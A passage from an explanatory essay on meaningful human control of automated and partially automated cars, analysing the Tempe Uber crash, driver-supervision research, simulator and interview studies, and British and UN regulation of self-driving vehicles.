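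Yang and colleagues also list steering or braking by too much or too little, which falls under the second row in Leveson's scheme. Each entry can be turned into a limit. For the third, the pilot must start to brake while the gap is still longer than its stopping distance. At 75 mph, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, that distance is about 80 metres, and each second of delay adds another 34.

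The first two rows conflict, as Ford found when it chose its 65 mph cut-off. STPA requires engineers to write down both hazards but gives no method for trading one off against the other.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. The sensors may send wrong information, the controller's model may be wrong, or the vehicle may not carry out a correct command. Yang and colleagues leave this step to later work. Proving an automated car safe by test driving alone could take billions of miles, and they expect the method to help with this problem. Analysts would derive dangerous scenarios from the control structure instead of collecting them and hoping the list is complete. This is promising, but the published results are preliminary. The count of 24 control flows leaves out the tactical controller, which Yang and colleagues call the most critical of the three controllers.

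### The Tempe crash, layer by layer

The Tempe crash is an example of what the fourth step is meant to find, and it involved the vehicle and every layer above it. The NTSB's report does not use STAMP, but it contains most of the information needed to build a control structure.

At the lowest layer of control, the driving software had a wrong model of Elaine Herzberg. The radar first classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Whenever the label changed, the program discarded its record of where she had been and predicted her path from scratch. It treated her as stationary or moving along the next lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

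The software still did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could step in. It did not alert her during that second. By the end of the delay, braking at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber's design did not allow hard braking only to make a collision less severe. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

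Volvo's automatic braking system might have enforced the missing limit. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and the system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched the system off because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

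The operator was supposed to constrain the software. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing in the car detected her inattention or told anyone about it.

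The operator's supervisors were meant to constrain her, and they could monitor her through a camera that filmed the operator in each car. They rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, of whom Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The company therefore knew that operators used their phones while supervising the software, but it did not begin routine checks. The operator had received a performance award in the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

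That autumn Uber had also removed the second operator from each car. A new tablet made it easier to log unusual events, and with one person per car the company could run more cars. The second operator had helped watch the road and had been a reminder to the first to do the same. The remaining operator lost that support and also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Perhaps the most instructive gap was between Uber's operator training and its software. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this hazard on a closed course with motorised dummies, but left it out of the software. Operators could log such encounters on the tablet, but the NTSB does not establish whether those reports failed to reach the engineers or reached them without effect.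 Comparing the training with the software should have been a safety manager's job, but Uber's test division had neither a safety department nor a dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also had those duties.

Arizona should have constrained Uber. The governor's 2015 order required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, be able to direct it if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies that tested with nobody on board, though the state had no process for checking the statement's accuracy. Uber did not have to submit one because it had an operator in the car, so the state was relying on the same distracted person as the company and its software.

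The federal layer of oversight was just as weak. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, had none for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. By the time of the investigators' report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. Uber submitted its first in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash.

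Uber could have fixed much of this earlier, as its later changes show. It put the second operator back. New cameras sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds. The software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, and could brake hard to soften a crash. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Uber also created a safety department independent of the development team and let any employee ask for testing to stop. For the upper layers, NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review a company's safety plan before issuing a permit.

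### Mapping a whole country

The Tempe crash could be mapped in hindsight because investigators spent 20 months collecting the evidence. In *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system*, Read, McLean and colleagues (2023) tried to find the gaps in a national control structure in advance. They studied how Australia manages first-of-a-kind road technologies, and considered risks to privacy, security and justice as well as safety.

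The researchers drafted the structure in three two-hour workshops among themselves, extending an earlier map of how one Australian state controls dangerous driving. Ten outside experts then reviewed it layer by layer in a two-hour online workshop. The experts came from government, universities, consultancies, industry bodies and technology developers, and had an average of 18.5 years' experience in other road transport roles. Two examples guided the discussion: cameras that use AI to catch drivers holding phones, and Level 4 vehicles. The researchers revised the map and sent it back to the experts, two of whom commented further.

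| Layer | Actors: development / operations | Examples of what it sends down | Examples of what it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliaments and legislatures | 10 / 11 | Laws, policy directives | Government reports, lobbying, draft legislation |
| Government agencies, industry associations, user groups, courts, universities | 28 / 33 | Standards, codes of practice, penalties | Research findings, injury and traffic data |
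| Operational delivery and management | 19 / 25 | Training, targets, recalls, driver licensing | Performance, crash and software error reports |
| Project teams / local managers and supervisors | 11 / 17 | System requirements, driving instruction, signal control | Incident reports, infrastructure audits |

Design, construction and testing are below these layers on one side, and vehicles, road users and the road environment on the other. Thirteen international actors influence both sides. They include foreign vehicle makers, because Australia has none of its own. Many actors appear on both sides, so adding the two sides' totals would count them twice.

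To find the gaps, three members of the team first reviewed the experts' discussion, in which gaps had come up unprompted. They then compared each control on the map with published control structures for civil aviation, rail, construction and a military missile-simulation exercise. Where another domain had something that roads lacked, they discussed whether it would help manage new technology. They also added gaps from their own research.

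Several of the missing controls were laws. Australia had no independent regulator for road safety as a whole. It planned a regulator for automated vehicles already in service, but Read and colleagues expected this to have little influence on vehicle design. The national transport safety investigator covered aviation, rail and shipping but not roads. A few years earlier, Neville Stanton and colleagues had analysed the Tempe crash with several systems methods, and Read and colleagues cite that work for the view that an independent crash investigator is essential. Driver licensing did not account for people who use automated vehicles, and no law banned importing devices designed to evade phone-detection cameras.

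Another missing control is a requirement for manufacturers to disclose the limits they find in testing. A manufacturer that learns its cameras recognise objects poorly in certain weather does not have to tell governments, dealers or buyers. With that information, a road authority could put up warning signs and a dealer could brief new owners. Buyers elsewhere can also be left uninformed, as with Ford's 65 mph cut-off.

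Nobody collected feedback data on whether the workforce had enough expertise in AI, or monitored how people work around or modify a technology in use. For example, people may text on a smartwatch that the cameras miss, or remove a car's safety restrictions. Read and colleagues suggest inspecting vehicles and monitoring online advertisements for modifications.

The most important gap for automated driving may be that governments could not track how ordinary behaviour changes over time. In a 2004 experiment, drivers using adaptive cruise control did more of a secondary task and reacted more slowly to hazards, even though the trial was short. Cyclists who learn that automated cars always give way might start pulling out in front of them, and then in front of cars with human drivers. Read and colleagues knew of no road system that could monitor such changes continuously. They suggest that AI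 could classify behaviour from large amounts of data, but acknowledge that this would raise privacy concerns.

The study is better evidence of what is missing than of what would help. The researchers decided which differences counted as gaps and did not measure whether filling any of them reduces crashes. The United States already had the independent crash investigator that Australia lacked, but the NTSB could only start work in Tempe after somebody had died. Read and colleagues acknowledge that a long list of actors and controls does not show that the controls work, and may even be a warning sign, since dozens of agencies have to coordinate. They also report criticisms that STAMP can encourage micromanagement and lead people to wait for problems to show up in feedback, and that evidence that STPA gives reliable results is limited.

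### Loops with signs, and the bow tie

A control structure shows who reports to whom but not how their actions build up over time, which causal loop diagrams are meant to show. These diagrams use arrows to connect quantities instead of people. A plus sign on an arrow means the second quantity moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign means it moves in the opposite direction. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, meaning it amplifies a change, and a loop with an odd number is balancing, meaning it counteracts the change. Modellers also mark arrows where the effect is delayed.

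Complacency makes a good example:

Trouble-free miles → (+) trust → (−) attention → (−) dangerous events → (−) trouble-free miles

This loop has three minus signs, so it is balancing. A near miss or a crash eventually corrects trust, but the better the automation, the longer that takes to happen. The Delft group's diagram cannot show this because it represents learning as a single circular arrow.

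Harrison, Stanford and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the influence of connected and automated mobility on the liveability of cities*, applied the technique to a much larger question. They held an online workshop with 15 transport professionals from American regions and European cities, and a representative of a European cities' network, and built a diagram from the discussion. They deliberately did not specify what kind of automated transport the participants should imagine. The planners cared mainly about residents' quality of life, and about automated vehicles only as far as they improved it. Harrison and colleagues warn that making travel easier may lead people to travel more, which would increase congestion and emissions. A crash investigation would not find these harms, but a diagram of this kind also doesn't show who should address them.

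Engineers in the chemical industry used bow-tie diagrams to analyse accidents, with the critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) add nested layers around the event, from the person and machine outwards to organisations, societies and the planet. Further layers for physical, cognitive, ethical and legal matters cut across these. In a diagram of the Tempe crash, the last 5.6 seconds would be in the centre, Uber's removal of the second operator would be on the left in the layer for organisations, and the prosecution would be on the right in the layer for society.

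The map usefully distinguishes direct control, in which somebody acts and sees the result at once, from indirect control, in which somebody sets rules or trains people beforehand. Flemisch and colleagues argue that the effect of indirect control becomes less predictable the further it is from the event and the more complex the system, until most people would no longer call it control. This is awkward for the Delft view, which gives a good deal of credit to legislators and designers who acted years earlier. But the map offers no way to tell where indirect control stops counting as control. Flemisch and colleagues describe it as a rough mind map, and unlike STPA, it has no procedure that would lead two analysts to the same answer.

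### Safe behaviour and responsible people

A control structure is better than a reasons-based model at revealing what is missing, because every limit needs someone to enforce it and some way of checking it, and an analyst can go through the limits one by one. The Delft diagram would have arrows from regulators and society to Uber, but nothing in it would prompt anyone to count how often supervisors watched the recordings. But STPA begins with a list of losses, and the method does not determine whose losses are included. If the analysts leave out the fear of a cyclist whom a car passes too closely, no later step will add it. The Delft researchers at least raise this problem openly when they ask whose reasons count.

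The two also overlap despite their different vocabulary. Tracing requires somebody who understands what the system can do, which in Leveson's terms is a controller with an accurate model. People get and keep such a model through feedback, so an Uber engineer who never heard about jaywalkers could not have met the tracing condition, however conscientious.

A control structure does not supply the other half of tracing, a person who accepts responsibility. Critics can object that safe behaviour and responsible people are different goals. A fleet could run for years without a crash while nobody involved felt answerable for it, and everyone at a company could take responsibility seriously and still miss a fault. Flemisch and colleagues make a similar distinction with a drug dealer whose attack dog obeys perfectly. The dealer has effective control, but it is not meaningful in their sense because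 it does not serve the other people it affects.

System-safety engineering assigns responsibility by giving each box in the control structure duties. This covers the active responsibility gap, but it does not settle who deserves blame after a crash. The control structure for the Tempe crash shows failures at every level from the operator to the federal government, but not how to divide the blame among them.

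Many safety investigators would say this is deliberate. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages. The usual reason for such rules is that people hide mistakes when they expect punishment, and then the feedback stops. Uber may have had this problem. It encouraged operators to report their own violations and each other's, but it listed dismissal as the penalty for using a phone at the wheel, and nobody ever reported the Tempe operator.

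## Control as something the driver must be able to exercise

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, judge control by what the person using the machine can do when it matters. For a Level 2 car, their argument is largely about time. New rules, recalls and software updates can prevent future crashes, but when the car misses a hazard, only the driver can act in the seconds that remain, and the law will hold the driver responsible afterwards. Control is therefore meaningful only if an ordinary driver can notice that something is wrong, work out what to do and do it in time. Otherwise, even with good regulation, the driver is unfairly held responsible for a harm they had no real chance to prevent.

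*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* calls this position the "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher M. C. Elish. The driver absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 treat control as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly, which made sense when that person was steering all the time.

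In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large reviewed research on how long drivers need to resume control. In one study, drivers had 4, 6 or 8 seconds' notice of a takeover, and those given 8 seconds performed about as well as people driving manually. Researchers in another study put the safe minimum at 7 seconds. After resuming control, drivers may need 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. Banks and colleagues want designers to know the whole range of response times, because a warning timed for the median driver comes too late for half of drivers.

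Those drivers at least had a warning. In a silent failure, the system misses the hazard and gives no warning, so the driver has to notice it unaided. The San Antonio driver was looking at a screen and not at the stopped Honda, and human-factors researchers would say that supervising an automated system makes people inattentive in this way.

### Why supervising is harder than driving

Driving by hand keeps people alert because they must keep responding to the road. Supervising an automated vehicle requires much less of them. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, cite evidence that drivers' attention then shrinks to match the smaller task. Drivers lose track of the situation and react late or incoherently when something happens. Calvert and colleagues stress that this results from how human cognition works and isn't purely a choice.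 Telling drivers to stay alert therefore has a limited effect.

Complacency adds to the problem. The design researcher Donald Norman has argued that automation is most dangerous when it behaves reliably most of the time. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot struck a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Banks and colleagues report that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes, although Autopilot displays an instruction to keep them there.

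Drivers can also lose track of what the car is doing and what it has left to them, a problem researchers call mode confusion. A sudden handover makes this more likely and may also startle the driver. Banks and colleagues attribute some of the confusion to marketing. The name "Autopilot" suggests a car that drives itself, and a Tesla representative at first told the researcher Mica Endsley that the automated systems were 100 per cent reliable.

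The last problem is loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", one of which is that operators who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it. A supervising driver steers less, so they get less practice for the moments when the software fails, which tend to be difficult.

Partial automation may still prevent more crashes than it causes, because a car may brake for hazards that its driver would have missed. Even if it does, the human-factors argument holds, because it concerns whether the person blamed for a remaining crash could have done anything about it.

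### Scoring a crash

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues assessed three crashes against the tracking and tracing conditions: the Tempe crash, the Florida crash, and a May 2018 crash in California, where a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car and the Tesla's driver suffered minor injuries.

Calvert and colleagues judged that all three vehicles failed tracking, since people want a car to brake or swerve before it hits something and none did so adequately. They also judged that nobody met both halves of the tracing condition, which they call a gap in control. Drivers could be expected to know that they might have to answer for a crash, but the evidence on monitoring made it doubtful that they understood the system's limits or their own ability to react to a failure. The designers knew the limits, since they had told drivers to watch the road, but their companies had mostly used such disclaimers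 to avoid responsibility.

The same Delft project produced a way to put numbers on tracing, the evaluation cascade. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control* describes it, an assessor works through four aspects in order:

- A: whether somebody or something has operational control of the vehicle
- B: whether a human is involved
- C: whether that human can understand and use the system
- D: whether that human understands their moral responsibility for it

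The assessor scores each candidate on each aspect from 0 to 5 and keeps the highest score for each aspect. The scores then cascade from A to D. At B, the assessor carries forward the lower of the A and B scores, then does the same at C and D. The score after D is the final one, so a low score on one aspect limits every score after it. In the project's example, a car that either a human or the software could drive scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score was 2.

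*Gaps in the control* gives verdicts on the crashes it examines but does not score them. The scores below for the Florida crash are illustrative and were chosen to match those verdicts.

| Aspect | Driver | Designers | Highest | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Operational control | 0 | 0 | 5 (the software) | 5 |
| B: Human involvement | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: Understanding and ability | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
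| D: Moral responsibility | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The rule gives the crash a final score of 4 out of 5, which suggests good control, although Calvert and colleagues found a gap. It combines the designers' understanding with the driver's sense of responsibility, but tracing requires one person who has both. The rule should first take the lower of C and D for each person, then use the highest of those scores. Here both the designers and the driver score 1, so the final score is 1.

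The Delft team presents the cascade as a compressed concept that users can refine, so this problem does not necessarily invalidate it. The scores would still be one assessor's opinion, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

If failing to brake for an obstacle counts as a failure of tracking, almost any car that hits something will fail the crash analysis, and the analysis cannot show whether the same car was under control the day before. Calvert and colleagues did not know the state of either Tesla driver, so they inferred from general research that the drivers could not monitor properly. They acknowledge that a human driving the car might have crashed too.

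### What Tesla drivers reported

Interviews can show more of ordinary driving. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, an early-access feature that also made turns and lane changes on ordinary roads. They left out four interviews held in German. The original interviewers had found most of the participants through Tesla groups on social media and talked to them on Zoom for an average of 78 minutes.

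Nobody had asked the drivers about meaningful human control, so the researchers looked for signs of it in the transcripts. To assess tracking, they searched for passages about four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. They classified each passage by whether the feature had worked as Tesla describes it, which they used to represent the manufacturer's expectations, and by whether the driver felt safe and trusted the feature.

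Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring did well on both in more than 80 per cent of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings were inconsistent. Some drivers credited them with preventing a crash, while others described a car that braked for no reason or would have driven over a piece of wood at highway speed. One driver's system restarted about every three seconds, sounding a collision alarm each time.

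Drivers sometimes disliked a feature even when it worked as designed. One complained that the car braked hard for a vehicle turning about 200 metres ahead, because a car behind might run into them. Another felt unsafe when the car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. A test against the manufacturer's specification would miss these failures of tracking.

Tracing was harder to establish. Suryana and colleagues used criteria from Tesla's instructions to assess whether drivers stayed alert with their hands on the wheel, were ready to correct the car, and accepted responsibility for it. They found that drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently and differed in confidence, and that the results depended on whether they used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta.

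The two conditions can also conflict. One driver trusted the car to stay in its lane and so paid less attention to lane position. Another had stopped thinking about lane keeping, and said that driving without the feature was "like starting out driving again". Suryana and colleagues count both as successes for tracking, since the car did what its driver wanted. In human-factors terms, they look like early complacency and loss of skill. But the second driver also said that the feature left more attention for the road ahead, so the net effect on safety could be positive or negative.

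An earlier analysis of the same interviews suggests that feeling safe is a poor guide to whether the car is doing what the driver wants. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, compared drivers' feelings with whether the car had accelerated, braked, changed lanes or kept its lane as they wished. Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had not acted as they wished, but this was also true in 13 of the 54 passages in which they felt safe. One driver felt safe because they nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. When the car braked suddenly, it was not tracking this driver's wishes, but the driver could step in, which is the kind of control that human-factors researchers care about most.

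The interviews have limits. Tesla enthusiasts who answer a social media post are not typical drivers, and Tesla had chosen the Full Self-Driving Beta users partly by their safety scores. People may also misjudge their own attentiveness or make it sound better than it was. The percentages are shares of passages, so talkative drivers count for more. The tracing criteria treat keeping both hands on the wheel as "knowledge", although someone can obey that rule without understanding what the car can do. Suryana and colleagues looked for an accountable person only among the drivers, so the study cannot show whether anybody at Tesla met the condition.

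### Sharing the wheel or trading it

Interviews depend on memory, whereas a simulator can record what drivers do when the software fails. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to compare two ways of dividing the steering between driver and software.

In haptic shared control, the driver and the software steer at the same time. The driver feels the software's steering as a force in the wheel and can go along with it or push against it. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. When the driver turns the wheel with more than a slight force, the software stops steering completely. It gradually resumes once the driver's force has stayed below that level for more than a second.

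Twenty-four people took part, wearing virtual-reality headsets and holding a steering wheel that could push back. Each trial covered about 1.4 kilometres of a two-lane rural road and lasted about 103 seconds. The speed was fixed at 50 km/h and there were no pedals, so participants could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane. After four practice runs, each person drove one trial manually and then eight with automation, four in each mode and in random order.

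Every automated trial included a silent failure, in which the software steered towards a motorcycle as though it had not detected it. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions and that they would have to step in.

George and colleagues made eight predictions about how the two modes would differ, and four held. The differences below are in standard deviations.

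| Measure | Prediction for shared control, compared with traded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | Held (1.33) |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Lower | Held (0.57) |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | Held (0.35) |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | Held (1.37) |
| Conflict between driver's and software's steering | Lower | No clear difference |
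| Rate of steering reversals | Lower | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Lower | No clear difference |
| Deviation from the software's path | Larger | No clear difference |

Shared control seems to have kept drivers more engaged and given them a larger margin, but the two largest differences may partly reflect how George and colleagues measured them. In shared control, they counted a reaction as starting when the driver's force opposed the software's, and in traded control, when the driver's force was enough to switch the software off. The definition of a takeover differed in a similar way. Time to collision was defined the same way in both modes, and it showed the smallest of the four differences, with a p-value of 0.03. That is weak evidence when researchers test eight predictions at once.

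Carmakers already sell something like shared control. At the time of the study by Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Ford's and Nissan's systems kept lane centring on while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla's and General Motors' did not. Hands-free modes lose the main advantage of sharing control, because drivers cannot feel forces in the wheel when their hands are off it.

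### Feeling in control

After each automated trial, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about having sufficient control and feeling responsible. George and colleagues derived most of the statements from four properties that other Delft researchers had set out for systems under meaningful human control. George's team also made 15 predictions linking the ratings to behaviour, and the results supported only one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

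Even that link is less reassuring than it sounds, because the software followed a recorded path without adapting to the driver, so it had no understanding of the driver to detect. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. A manufacturer could raise its score by softening the steering, without making the car any better at following its driver's reasons.

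A second link was statistically significant, but in the opposite direction from what George and colleagues expected. They had predicted that drivers who reacted quickly would feel more in control, but later reactions were associated with higher ratings for control. They suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may make drivers feel that they are doing more. They doubt that complacency explains the link, because drivers in shared control both reacted faster and gave higher ratings. This comparison doesn't rule out complacency, because the analysis had already accounted for the difference between the modes. Complacency could still explain why, within one mode, drivers who felt more in control reacted more slowly.

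Whatever the cause, this is a reason for caution about measuring control by asking drivers. A carmaker that refined its design to maximize the control drivers reported could end up with slower drivers. George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control does not show that the conditions for control are met.

Responsibility ratings were high in both modes. Telling people that they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even though the software failed in every trial. This troubles George and colleagues, who cite research in which people blamed drivers of partially automated cars for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. It is also a problem for the tracing condition, which requires drivers both to accept responsibility and to be able to fulfil it. A short instruction may easily achieve the first, but the second is much harder to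 provide.

In written comments, drivers said they liked being able to override the software easily and disliked forces that worked against their intentions. In traded control, some found it hard to readjust after an abrupt handover, and one felt less responsible when physically disengaged from the wheel. In shared control, one felt less responsible when the wheel forced a move. Distrust and dangerous moments made drivers feel more responsible, while monotonous stretches made them feel less responsible.

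Suryana (2026) goes further in one of the propositions of the doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, claiming that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The comments point that way, but "only" may be too strong. People would also have much less reason to buy a car that always seemed dangerous.

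The sample was small. The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36, and most had little experience of automated cars. George and colleagues say that their results are preliminary evidence for a method and should not be generalised. With so few participants, the experiment may also have missed real links between behaviour and feelings. The two modes were deliberately simple, without the warnings or takeover requests that a production car might give.

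From a human-factors view, the most important limit is that drivers had no time to become complacent. Each trial lasted under two minutes and included one software failure, and drivers knew that the software might fail. Fourteen minutes in a simulator cannot show whether shared control would still keep a driver ready after 10,000 miles without incident. George and colleagues ask for longer studies for a similar reason.

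### What training can and cannot restore

Training seems the obvious remedy if drivers lack the ability to supervise. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues argue that a driver needs both knowledge of how the system works and the practical skill to use it. Knowledge is easier to teach. A dealer could explain Ford's 65 mph cut-off in a minute. Skill takes practice, including practice with failures, which is safest in a simulator. George and colleagues recommend sessions like the ones they gave their participants, but their experiment had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the practice helped.

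In a focus group held by the Delft project, 11 Dutch driving examiners thought that carmakers were introducing assistance systems improperly because nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that buyers understood them. Some questioned whether there should be any training in these systems at all. Others preferred drivers to learn from experience, which leaves open who is responsible for the car while they are still learning.

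The examiners advised against making supervision a key part of driving or driver training. They thought supervising would take extensive instruction and personal qualities that not everyone has. This is the opinion of 11 people, but it agrees with the laboratory evidence on monitoring. A course can teach drivers what to look for, but it probably can't enable them to keep looking for hours when nothing happens.

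*Realising Meaningful Human Control* concludes that researchers should seriously try to train people, but its evidence on skill is thin because the pandemic reduced a planned simulator study to two trials with a researcher as the only participant. Lane keeping showed a learning curve over 81 repetitions, so useful skill may take far more practice than a new owner normally gets.

Drivers could learn partly from the car itself, through displays and warnings that adapt to them. A review of 340 papers for the Delft project found that research on such interfaces had concentrated on manual driving and Level 3 automation. There was less research on Level 2, where drivers most need help noticing silent failures.

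### The system modellers' reply

Researchers who model the whole traffic system accept most of this evidence but conclude that improving drivers cannot close the gap. Their clearest example is the truck platoon, in which lorries drive close behind one another and exchange speed and braking data by radio, so that each can respond almost at once to the one in front. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021), in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, point out that the drivers behind the leader have little or no operational control, yet current systems require them to monitor their lorries and stand ready to take over.

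If the gap between two lorries in a platoon is half a second and a driver needs a full second to brake, even an attentive, well-trained driver cannot brake in time. The operator could lengthen the gap, but that would reduce the fuel saved by driving close together. The safety of the following drivers therefore depends on the radio link, the braking software, the rules for where platoons may drive and the behaviour of the leader, all of which other people have to control.

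Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues argue in their crash analysis that giving someone responsibility for control does not make them able to exercise it. Manufacturers have known for years that people monitor badly, so when a design relies on perfect monitoring, a lapse is the designer's failure as well as the driver's. Ford's attention timer and Uber's removal of the second operator were design decisions of this kind. Even a better-trained driver would have had to compensate for them, whereas different decisions would have helped every driver.

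Human-factors researchers can agree with nearly all of that, and Banks and colleagues likewise criticise crash investigations that stop at human error. These researchers also test anything designers and regulators do by whether it leaves an ordinary, slightly bored driver able to act in time. If it does not, the choice is between giving the driver more of the driving to do and removing the duty to supervise. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues cite proposals to keep systems that need an immediate human response off the road. Removing the duty to supervise would also mean changing who is legally responsible, since a driver who no longer has to watch the road cannot fairly be blamed for missing what was on it.

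## Control through regulators and companies when nobody drives

When a car needs no supervising driver, the law has to give the driver's duties to somebody else. On the institutional view, those duties belong to the company that puts the vehicle on the road and the public authority that lets it stay there, because they have far more power over a driverless car than anyone else. A passenger did not choose the software and may have no brake pedal. The company's engineers wrote the software and can change it overnight in every car they run, and a regulator can order all of those cars off the road. Supporters of this view therefore want the law to name the people who hold this power before anything goes wrong, and to require them to report what happens.

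Assigning the duty in advance also narrows the responsibility gap that Matthias described. If a company has agreed to keep its vehicles safe as a condition of running them, it can't excuse itself by saying that the software behaved unexpectedly, because it agreed to watch for unexpected behavior. It is also well placed to do so. Driverless vehicles tend to carry many sensors and record a lot of data, so companies can generally report their crashes in detail, as NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) points out. In Tempe, however, nobody was required to tell Arizona or NHTSA how well Uber's operator was supervising the car.

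The strength of the argument depends on what the law requires companies to report, how soon they must report it, and what the law allows the authority to do in response.

### Britain's authorised companies

Britain has written this view into law, but most of that law is not yet in force. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it can travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, with nobody monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. It must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The transport secretary authorises vehicles that pass, and each authorisation must state the places and circumstances in which they pass. This would make the operational design domain, which Ford set for itself with BlueCruise, a legal limit.

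Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with a good reputation and sound finances that is generally responsible for ensuring the vehicle continues to meet the test. A public register will list these companies. If the vehicle can travel with nobody on board ready to drive, the government can also require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during the journey. One company could therefore be responsible for how a robotaxi drives and another for dealing with problems such as the vehicle getting stuck.

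Some authorised cars will still have a person in the driving seat who may have to take over. That person will not be liable for how the car drives while it drives itself. The government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that the authorised company will face civil sanctions instead. The car must give enough warning before a takeover, keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope if the person does not respond. These rules largely meet the human-factors objection to blaming people for lapses that the design made likely.

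The Act leaves most of the reporting duties to regulations that ministers have yet to make. These can require a company to share data with the government, other public bodies, or private firms such as insurers, as long as the regulations state the purpose. The transport secretary can also send a company an information notice, which demands specific information by a set date. There is no general deadline for crash reports yet.

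The powers to act on a report are much clearer. The transport secretary can narrow, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the company has broken a requirement, or if the vehicle no longer passes the test or has committed even one traffic infraction. If the transport secretary only suspects one of these problems, they can suspend the authorisation temporarily during an enquiry, and the suspension can take effect as soon as the notice goes out. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* adds that the transport secretary must assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year.

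None of these powers was in force in May 2026, and the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The next consultation, on the wider framework, is expected around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that the draft principles concentrate on the stage before deployment and do not expressly address data collection or monitoring. Ministers can reply that those matters belong in the later regulations, but Parliament may have to vote on what counts as safe before anyone has decided how to check it.

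Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in AI-driven cars in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. For now, human control in these cars is more like the arrangement in Tempe than the one in the Act.

### The UN rules

Many countries base their vehicle law on rules agreed at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under these rules, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

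UN Regulation 171, the 2024 rule for Level 2 systems, requires the manufacturer to monitor how the system performs in use and report to the authority that approved it at least once a year, and sooner after a safety-critical event. That authority can then require changes or withdraw its approval. UNECE has since amended the rule. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that Tesla has renamed its Full Self-Driving feature in Europe and that the amended rule could help the feature win approval there.

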